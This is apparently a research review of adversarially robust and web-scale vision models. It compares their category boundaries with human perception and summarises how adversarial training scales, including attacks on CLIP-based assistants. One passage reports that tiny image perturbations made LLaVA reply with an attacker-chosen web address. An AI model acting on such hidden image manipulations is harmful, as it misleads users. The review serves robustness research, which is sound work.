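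The difference between robust and ordinary networks remains despite this objection. Both had the same architecture and could be used to change images by the same amount, but only changes made with the robust networks moved people's answers to chosen categories. The robust networks' features must overlap more with people's, at least for the animals and photographs tested. The metamers support the same conclusion, and they start from noise rather than from a photograph that already contains something recognisable.

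People might also have quirks that nobody can detect, because making a human metamer would require access to all the activity in someone's visual system. If so, an unrecognisable metamer might reflect an ordinary difference between two observers rather than a fault specific to machines. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and better handling of fine detail both reduce such quirks in models, so a system can recognise objects without having so many.

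A harder test is to search for images on which a model and a person are likely to disagree. Controversial stimuli are images designed so that two models confidently assign them to different categories, which means at least one model must disagree with any person's classification of each image.

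## Do robust models draw category boundaries where people do?

A category boundary separates the images that an observer puts in one category from those it puts in another, such as handwritten 3s from 7s. Two observers with identical boundaries would agree on every possible image, however strange. Nobody can test every image, so researchers look for those most likely to expose a difference. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) designed images that made two models disagree, then asked people what they saw.

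### Why a fixed set of images is an easier test

Accurate models mostly give the same answers on ordinary photographs, because each photograph usually has one right answer. Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, compared 1,355 vision models and found that they disagreed strongly on only a minority of the photographs in two standard test sets. The other photographs reveal little about which model's answers are closer to people's.

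A model can also classify images correctly by using cues that no person would use. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could improve its accuracy by detecting traces of the camera. It might then be more accurate than a network that ignores those traces, even though it is less like a person.

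Adversarial examples are a harder test, but using them requires assuming that the change to the image doesn't change the right answer. Controversial stimuli don't require this assumption. If one model classifies an image with high confidence as a 7 and not a 3, and another does the opposite, any human answer contradicts at least one of them, and it contradicts both if people see neither digit.

To create such an image, Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed its pixels step by step to raise this score:

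$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\; 1-p_A(3\mid x),\; p_B(3\mid x),\; 1-p_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

Here *p*_A(7 | *x*) is the probability model A gives to a 7 being present in image *x*. Suppose model A gives 95% to a 7 and 2% to a 3, while model B gives 90% to a 3 and 10% to a 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, and the score is the lowest of them, 0.90, so a high value for one model cannot offset a low value for the other. Golan and colleagues used only images that scored at least 0.75. No such image would exist if the two models had exactly the same boundaries.

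### Digits and tiny photographs

Golan and colleagues first tested nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. They could rate several digits as likely, or none.

Images on which two ordinary networks disagreed usually meant nothing to people. When one of the two networks had been adversarially trained with an l2 budget, the images showed traces of real digits, and people tended to see the digit that the robust network assigned. Over the whole experiment, this network predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary networks did, but a robust network trained with an l-infinity budget did not. The best predictor was a generative model, which had learned how each digit varies and classified each image as the digit that best explained it.

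The second experiment used CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, seven models and 60 people. JEM-20, a hybrid model trained both to label images and to estimate how probable they are, predicted people's ratings best. The two robust networks came next, ahead of all the ordinary ones. On the controversial images alone, the robust networks and JEM-20 did not differ significantly. On ordinary photographs, a network pretrained on ImageNet without adversarial training did best. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

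As Reznik and colleagues summarise this work, people tended to agree with a robust model over an ordinary one, but the images used to make two robust models disagree were often unrecognisable. These images show a clear difference from human vision, but they provide little evidence of where a network separates cats from horses. Standard training teaches a classifier to tell objects apart, not to reject images that contain no object. However, Golan and colleagues trained one network with many pictures that were not digits and found that it still detected digits in meaningless images.

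Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that when people guess what a meaningless image shows, their agreement with networks is weak and depends on which images the experimenters choose. A better test of category boundaries needs images in which people can see an object.

### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues made such images for ImageNet networks in 2026. Instead of changing pixels directly, they searched among the pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, can produce. BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a category into a picture. The search adjusted those numbers and two more, which set the mix of two target categories, A and B. It aimed to make this quantity as small as possible:

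$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_1(A\mid x) - \log p_2(B\mid x)$$

The result is zero only if the first network classifies the image as A and the second classifies it as B, both with full confidence. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidate images and moved its search towards the best ones.

The targets came from eight ImageNet categories, four of them animals (including lions and golden retrievers) and four vehicles (including race cars and container ships). The researchers used four networks, which form six pairs. For each pair, they made three images for every way of assigning a different category to each network, giving 1,008 images. All contained object-like forms, though some were hard to describe.

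Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgments. They chose between the two target categories, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each network's choice matched a person's on the 504 images designed to make it disagree with another network. All four networks had adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

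| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people on images aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

Guessing would match people's answers 50% of the time. Ten people judged each image, and the majority choice of nine matched the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so inconsistent human answers do not explain the networks' low scores. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the networks matched them only 45% to 55% of the time, and when people said they were certain, the networks matched 48% to 53% of their answers.

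A measure that also accounts for confidence gave slightly better results. It ranks each network's preferences from weak to strong and compares them with people's confidence ratings. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, but the two transformers' scores were not.

### How much does a score of 50% show?

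Selecting images for disagreement lowers the scores of the networks being tested. On every image, the two targeted networks give opposite categories, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. If 60% of the answers match one network, 40% must match the other. Each network is paired with the other three equally often, so the four scores in the table must average 50%, however good the networks are.

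The design does not force each network to score 50%, though. Reznik and colleagues replaced the human answers with simulated ones based on one network's preferences, adding enough randomness to match the real disagreement between people. That network then scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images aimed at it. A truly human-like network would therefore have scored well above 50%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

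The simulation only partly addresses the objection. It shows that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the other three. But four networks that each made very few errors could also score about 50%, because the search would find those errors. So the score doesn't measure how often robust networks disagree with people in general.

The disagreements were fairly easy to find, however. Reznik and colleagues ran eight searches for each combination of networks and categories, which produced 991 of the 1,008 images they needed. Each network's answers also differed from people's on about half of the images targeting it. All four networks therefore make many confident errors on images that BigGAN can generate.

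Scores on images aimed at other networks are a fairer measure of the gap. On these, the same four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Many of the errors on targeted images are therefore specific to one network, much like Feather and colleagues' metamers, but a gap of 14 points remains for networks that the images did not target.

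This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the researchers chose images that robust networks disagreed on. If they could have designed images that four particular people disagreed on, other people might have agreed with one another less on those images too.

Among the 17 models, neither greater robustness nor higher clean accuracy went with significantly greater agreement with people. But a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant even in a single test. The result suggests that making a robust model more robust does not bring its boundaries much closer to people's. Because all the models were already robust, with accuracy under AutoAttack between 39% and 61%, it doesn't show whether switching from ordinary to adversarial training helps. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that it can.

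### Why robustness leaves room for disagreement

Reznik and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training images. Beyond the perturbation budget, the training doesn't directly constrain where one category ends and another begins.

The budget is small compared with the distance between photographs. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel image by the full 4 steps that these networks' budget allows produces an l2 change of only about 6, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

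A series of images could gradually turn a photograph of a lion into one of a golden retriever 130 units away. Adversarial training on the two photographs directly controls a network's labels for at most about the first 6 units from either end. One network could switch from "lion" to "golden retriever" after 20 units and another after 110, and both would still resist every allowed attack on these two photographs. They would label the images between those two points differently, even if people consistently switched near the middle. Other training photographs would narrow the range of possible boundaries but would not settle where the boundary should lie.

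Golan and colleagues add that a network can be wrong to keep the same answer even when the change to an image stays within the budget. If the budget is large enough, a person can sometimes redraw the image within it so that it belongs to another category. A network that resists every change of that size would keep the old answer, so perfect robustness would make it less human-like.

Adversarial training does have effects beyond its perturbation budget, though. Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to design image changes ten times larger than the budget it was trained with, and these changes often led people to name the animal the researchers had chosen. This is compatible with Reznik and colleagues' finding, because a partial overlap between the network's features and people's would be enough to produce Gaziv's result.

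The norm used in adversarial training may matter too. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained with an l-infinity budget, but in the digit experiment the l2 network predicted people's ratings better than the l-infinity one. Robust networks trained with an l2 budget might therefore have more human-like boundaries than the ones in the 2026 study.

Reznik and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by measuring whether agreement with people falls as images move further from natural photographs. They also had only one trained copy of each network, so some of the disagreement could come from chance differences in training. Comparing several copies of the same robust network would show how much.

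### Do web-scale models do any better?

Reznik and colleagues did not test any web-scale model without adversarial training. Their results are strong evidence that robustness is not enough for human-like category boundaries, but they don't show that scale works better. No published study appears to have run the same kind of test on a large image-text model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, compared 11 classifiers, including one pretrained on a very large collection of Instagram photographs and their hashtags. They searched 168,000 Flickr photographs for those on which two of the classifiers confidently gave very different answers. Five graduate students then checked whether each answer was right for 1,650 of these photographs. EfficientNet-B7 ranked first and the Instagram model second, although the Instagram model was more accurate on ImageNet.

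The study by Wang and colleagues is weak evidence about category boundaries. It left out photographs on which either classifier being compared was less than 80% confident, partly because such images tend to lie near a boundary. It also measured which classifier was correct, rather than how people divide up ambiguous images. None of the 11 classifiers had adversarial training.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured boundaries more directly. They used Stable Diffusion to make 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit by mixing CLIP's numerical representations of the two words, with "rabbit" making up 30% to 70% of the mixture. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose one of the two animals. The researchers fitted a curve to find the mixture at which an observer was equally likely to choose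 either.

People drew the boundary near the middle, at about 47% to 49% rabbit, depending on how strongly the words guided the image generator. Eight ordinary ImageNet classifiers switched earlier, at about 36% to 46%. People were also closer to the middle in a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, but the gap was smaller. The classifiers included convolutional networks and a transformer, and most had similar boundaries, so architecture probably isn't the main cause of the gap.

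Part of the difference may come from the categories, because the only ImageNet duck categories in the test were drakes and one species of merganser. A picture could look like a duck to people without strongly resembling either. Hu and colleagues did not test CLIP as a classifier, or any robust or multimodal model, but their method could compare all these models on the same scale without choosing images that penalise particular ones.

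Data from people can also move a model's boundaries. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* used a diffusion model to make images of digits that either left one classifier unsure or made two classifiers disagree, and collected answers from 246 people on almost 20,000 images. Many of the images also divided people, but not always the same ones that a network found uncertain. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08. Training it on some of the human answers raised the correlation to 0.74 on images held back for testing. This shows that an ordinary network can learn from people's answers where they become unsure, at least for digits.

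### Would a generative model help?

Golan and colleagues' best models in both experiments had learned what images look like as well as how to label them. Such training might help with images unlike the training photographs, where adversarial training gives no direct guidance, because the model has to estimate whether an image is a plausible member of a category. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte takes the results as evidence that human vision combines quick labelling with generative computation. But the experiments covered only digits and tiny photographs, and the model that performed best on digits reportedly did not work on the photographs.

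Generative training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer when a photograph changes slightly, either. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier from a kind of diffusion model. It chose the label under which the image was most probable, and was right on 95% of ordinary images. When they attacked 216 images with small changes, it got every one wrong. The attack succeeded even though the model, unlike some earlier generative models, correctly assigned a lower probability to a blend of two photographs than to the photographs themselves.

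Imagen makes human-like errors when used as a classifier, so large generators are worth testing. But Reznik and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether generative classifiers have more human-like boundaries at ImageNet scale. Their search could help to find out, and because it needs only a model's output probabilities, it also works on models whose internals are secret.

Running CLIP or a generative classifier on the existing 1,008 images would be a useful start, but not an equal test. The robust networks' agreement with people rose from about 50% to between 65% and 72% when the images targeted other networks, and a new model would have the same advantage because none of the images target it. A fair comparison needs new images that web-scale and robust models classify differently, with people choosing between their answers. Including a version of each robust network trained without adversarial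 examples would also show how much adversarial training contributes.

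## Does scale bring adversarial robustness, and can the two be combined?

Tiny changes to an image don't alter what people see in it, and adversarial training specifically targets this trait. Measurements show that web-scale training hasn't given models the same trait, although it has given them other human abilities that nobody trained them for directly, such as recognising sketches.

### CLIP under attack

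Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested a large CLIP transformer on ImageNet and five related image collections. The model classified 76.6% of the unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% on all six collections under attack with the standard budget of 4/255. CLIP learned from about 300 times as many images as an ordinary ImageNet network, but the extra data gave it no measurable protection at this budget.

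Adding a language model does not help much either. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two multimodal models that use CLIP as their image encoder. LLaVA's score on a standard set of questions about pictures fell from 74.5% to 2.9% with a budget of 2/255, and to zero with 4/255. OpenFlamingo's fell from 48.5% to 1.8% and zero at the same budgets. In one example, LLaVA correctly described a photograph of a busy city street but responded to an altered copy with a web address the researchers had chosen.

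Both of these multimodal models are small and several years old. The largest commercial models are harder to assess, because the standard tests rely mostly on access to a model's parameters, which the developers keep secret. Schlarmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which larger changes to images fooled Google's Bard, but its result is not comparable with a score measured under a fixed limit on the size of the changes.

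### What more data does improve

Scale does help with changes that people can see. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They covered pictures with coloured geometric patterns, inserted other objects, added noise and blur, and used artistic versions of the same categories. They call these changes attacks, but they did not limit their size or tailor them to each model's parameters. For each model, they measured how often a correct answer became wrong. The average failure rate fell slowly with the number of training images, *n*:

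$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n$$

By this formula, a model trained on ImageNet fails about 36% of the time, and one trained on 22 billion images about 23%. A tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by only 3.2 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowers it by 13.4 points. Each figure includes some of the other's effect, because the larger models also tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59).

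The kind of data matters as well. The best model was the largest DINOv2, with a failure rate of 10.3%. Two image-text models, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to low-quality web captions. Still, for a given CLIP architecture, more data almost always helped.

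Six people also classified pictures from ten ImageNet categories with one of the geometric patterns laid over them. They were right more than 93% of the time even when the pattern was at its strongest. Ordinary models often became much less accurate at the faintest level. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with a similar pattern did much better, and this kind of training also helped with patterns of a different structure, but not with patterns in new colours. The robustness it gives is fairly narrow, and people don't need to practise on the patterns first.

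### Why would scale miss this gap?

Scale has improved models' accuracy on ordinary photographs, tolerance of noise and handling of unfamiliar images, but not their resistance to tiny changes designed to fool them. One argument for why is that most tests use a fixed set of images, so they measure how often a model fails on average and can miss failures that are rare but close by. The space of possible images has as many dimensions as an image has pixels, so failures can be too rare to find by chance and still exist close to almost every photograph.

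A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network's score for the right label is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel image, and the weights are equal in size but some are negative. If random noise moves every value up or down by one small step, most of the effects cancel out. A designed change moves every value by the same small step in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects add up to about 388 times the typical effect of the noise (the square root of 150,528). Testing on additional noisy pictures would almost never reveal such a change. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that tiny designed changes did more harm than heavy noise.

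The same argument casts doubt on adversarial training. If the method only finds and fixes failures one at a time, it will never fix them all, and larger images and more categories will make the task harder. Some who argue this also believe that people have no such weaknesses, and that vision systems therefore need a different design, perhaps one modelled on biology.

That last belief is doubtful. Guo and colleagues found that neurons in monkeys' visual systems respond strongly to small, deliberately designed changes to images, and Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to change which animal people reported seeing. The pessimism about adversarial training is easier to test, because researchers have now tried the method at web scale.

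### Making CLIP robust after training

The way to combine the two routes with the least compute is to give a finished web-scale model a short period of adversarial training. Croce and colleagues made their robust CLIP models this way, using two methods. The older method, TeCoA, trains CLIP only on the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and can distort what CLIP learned about everything else.

Schlarmann and colleagues' alternative, FARE, doesn't use labels. It trains the new image encoder φ to keep CLIP's original representations even under attack, by making this loss small:

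$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Here *x* is the clean photograph, *z* is the attacked one, and the subscript marks the original encoder. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give every clean training photograph the same representation as the original encoder does, and attacks within the budget would not change that representation. Because the representations stay similar, the new encoder can replace the original inside LLaVA without retraining the language model. FARE takes two passes over ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

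With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA answered 68.3% of the picture questions correctly on clean images and 30.5% under attacks of the same strength. With TeCoA, it answered 63.2% and 31.7% correctly. FARE therefore preserved more accuracy on clean images while giving about the same protection, but with either encoder, LLaVA lost roughly half its correct answers under attack.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

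Another option, which takes more compute, is to train on attacked images from the start. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained vision transformers this way on up to 1.3 billion web images, using a method called AdvXL. To keep the compute manageable, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, then trained briefly on full-sized images with stronger attacks. The final stage used ImageNet. The table shows how accuracy changed with network size, data and length of training. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step attack at 4/255.

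| Network | Training data | Images processed in first stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million labelled images | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 million labelled images | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
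| ViT-H/14 | 13 million labelled images | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million web images | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion web images | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The second and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same network and the same amount of training. More varied data added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points under attack. A larger network helped more when there was more data. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points under attack when trained on ImageNet, but 2.2 points when trained on the 13 million images. The gains from web data are much larger, but those networks also trained for much longer.

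After further training at higher resolution, the largest AdvXL network reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The previous best robust model in the comparison, a Swin-L trained only on ImageNet, reached 78.9% and 59.6%. So clean and robust accuracy rose together, although ordinary web-scale networks can reach about 89% on clean images.

These results also suggest that adversarial training does more than remove failures one at a time. AdvXL trained its networks only against l-infinity attacks, but the largest classified 70.4% of the test photographs correctly under l2 attacks with a budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained the same way. The largest network's accuracy under l-infinity attacks was almost the same, at 71.0%, so its robustness extends beyond the kind of changes used in training.

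AdvXL produces an ImageNet classifier. *Double Visual Defense*, whose lead author also led the AdvXL study, describes a robust model that keeps CLIP's ability to match images with any text. This model, ΔCLIP, was trained on attacked images from the same 1.3 billion-image collection, with both web captions and machine-written ones. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then under attack at 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE versions were trained at 4/255 as well.

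| Images | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% / 0% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 89.1% / 0% | 74.4% / 41.9% | 80.2% / 40.7% | 91.3% / 81.5% |
| Sketches | 61.0% / 0% | 54.2% / 34.3% | 56.7% / 30.9% | 68.3% / 57.4% |
| Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | 71.7% / 0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 63.3% / 42.9% |
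| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 77.5% / 0% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |

Short adversarial training on ImageNet cost CLIP much of what it had gained from the web. The damage looks modest on ImageNet itself but is severe on difficult photographs, where TeCoA and FARE lost most of CLIP's accuracy. (They started from a version of CLIP that takes smaller images and scores 70.8% on these photographs, so the true loss is slightly smaller than the table suggests.)

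ΔCLIP avoids much of this damage. It recognises sketches under attack almost as well as ordinary CLIP recognises them without an attack. But it is also larger than the other networks and was trained on more images with better captions, so we can't tell from the table how much of its lead comes from using attacks throughout training. It still scores 31 points below ordinary CLIP on difficult photographs, which weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that robustness came with little or no loss of accuracy on clean data.

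They also trained a version of LLaVA on top of ΔCLIP, again with attacked images. When they attacked this model, the changes sometimes formed readable writing in the image, although the attack was not designed to produce text. These examples are hand-picked, but they are consistent with results from smaller robust networks, where the changes that fool the network tend to be meaningful to people.

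Web photographs may not be the only way to reach this level of robustness. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet with the help of computer-generated images. However, some of the apparent progress from synthetic data may come from a close match between training and test images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that synthetic training data helps most on the test images that most resemble it. Training on only the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

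### How far can scaling go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where adversarial training would end up if computation were unlimited. They worked with CIFAR-10's tiny pictures and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic data, it has this form:

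$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. *E* is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. *B* and *E* are larger for imperfect data, so poor pictures make extra data less useful and worsen the best possible result.

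The formula showed that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data they used. By balancing network size and data better, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost three points above the previous record, and 93.7% on clean pictures.

However, it predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with perfect data. Reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, almost a billion times as many as the best network needed (somewhat more than 10²¹). That much computation would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The prediction extrapolates a long way from one kind of convolutional network, so its details could easily be wrong, and a more efficient training method would also change it.

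### When an attack changes what people see

A limit of 90% could mean that adversarial training is flawed, or that some of the attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each picture and reported their confidence.

The three people were right on about 64% of these pictures, and GPT-4 on 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the original versions of the same pictures, so the attacks had affected them too. If people got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy over the whole test would be 90.5%, very close to the limit the formula predicts.

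The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four observers named the original object, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most observers made the same mistake as the network. For instance, a picture labelled "horse" might now clearly show some other animal. Most of the other invalid pictures were too unclear to identify.

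A network that gets 100% on this test would have to call such a picture a horse even though people no longer see one. Perfect robust accuracy is therefore the wrong target for a human-like model, as Golan and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds. A better target is for the model to change its answer exactly when people change theirs.

After this correction, 1,902 of the pictures the network got wrong, or 72%, still count as valid. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

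The close match between the two 90% figures may also be partly a coincidence. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project and were tested on pictures designed to fool one particular network. As networks become more robust, the changes needed to fool them look more meaningful, so attacks on a better network might mislead people more often. The share of invalid pictures may also differ for ImageNet, because its images are much larger and the usual limit on changes to an image is half the size.

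### Do human-like models resist attack better?

If scale makes a model more human-like in other ways, some robustness might follow as a side effect. Hoak and colleagues found only a weak link between human-likeness and robustness in an analysis of 118 models. They later repeated the analysis with 144 models, including some with adversarial training, and 105 Brain-Score measures. They used perturbation budgets well below the usual 4/255, because larger ones push the robust accuracy of many models towards zero, leaving no differences between them to compare. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each kind of average score explained.

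| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neural responses | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% (not significant) |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Accuracy on visual tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% (not significant) |

In Hoak and colleagues' earlier analysis, the highest figures were 13% for neural responses and 27% for visual tasks, so the relationship weakened as they added models.

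Some individual measures correlated more strongly with robustness than the averages did. At the strongest attack, the neural measure with the highest correlation was similarity to responses in V2, the second visual area, to natural-looking textures. Among the visual tasks, cue-conflict images again gave the highest correlations. Under weak attacks, robust models also tended to respond more like people to silhouettes with a distorted overall shape. The distortion makes silhouettes harder for people to recognise but has little effect on many networks. Many other behavioural measures, and several measures based on brain scans, correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks.

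None of these relationships is strong. The paper plots them on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4, and even a correlation of 0.4 would account for only 16% of the variation. There are also 315 correlations (105 measures at three budgets), so about 16 would pass the usual significance test by chance if no real relationship existed.

A few adversarially trained models could also produce the correlations by themselves. If 14 of the 144 models were robust and averaged 1.5 standard deviations higher on a measure of shape bias than the 130 non-robust models, the overall correlation would be about 0.4, even with no correlation between shape bias and robustness within either group. This is plausible because adversarial training is known to raise shape bias.

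Hoak and colleagues did not repeat the analysis without the robust models, so it is unclear whether any of the correlations would remain. They found that the robust models form a tight cluster when all 144 models are arranged by their Brain-Score results, while the fragile ones are spread widely. They take this as a sign that the right kind of human-likeness leads to robustness. But adversarial training could just as well cause both the robustness and the shared profile. Checking for a correlation among the ordinary models alone would be a simple way to separate these explanations.

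### Has anyone tested the combination for human-likeness?

Similarity judgments are the only main measure on which a model combining scale and adversarial training has been compared directly with its ordinary version. Robust CLIP models did better than ordinary CLIP at perceptual similarity and about the same or slightly worse at similarity of meaning. These models had only a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet, and this way of combining the two does the most damage to what CLIP learned from the web.

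No published study appears to report error consistency or shape bias for AdvXL or ΔCLIP. The papers that introduced them measure accuracy, resistance to attack and, for ΔCLIP, performance on language tasks. Their category boundaries are also untested. Reznik and colleagues took their 17 additional robust models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in February 2025, but the most robust of them scored 61% under AutoAttack, ten percentage points below the largest AdvXL network.

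ΔCLIP's accuracy gives a small clue about what such a test might find. It beats ordinary CLIP on sketches, where more accurate models have tended to make more human-like errors, so its errors might be more human-like too. Its weakness on difficult photographs suggests the opposite, because people handle unusual views of objects well.

A test of AdvXL would also need to control for image size, because its networks did most of their training on images only 84 or 112 pixels wide, which contain little fine detail. A high shape bias could come from those small images rather than from the attacks, since shrinking the input alone raises OpenCLIP's shape bias. The fairest design would train four versions of one transformer on the same schedule of image sizes, using either ImageNet or web images, with and without attacks. Comparing their error consistency and shape bias would show how much web images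 and attacks each contribute, and whether their gains add together.
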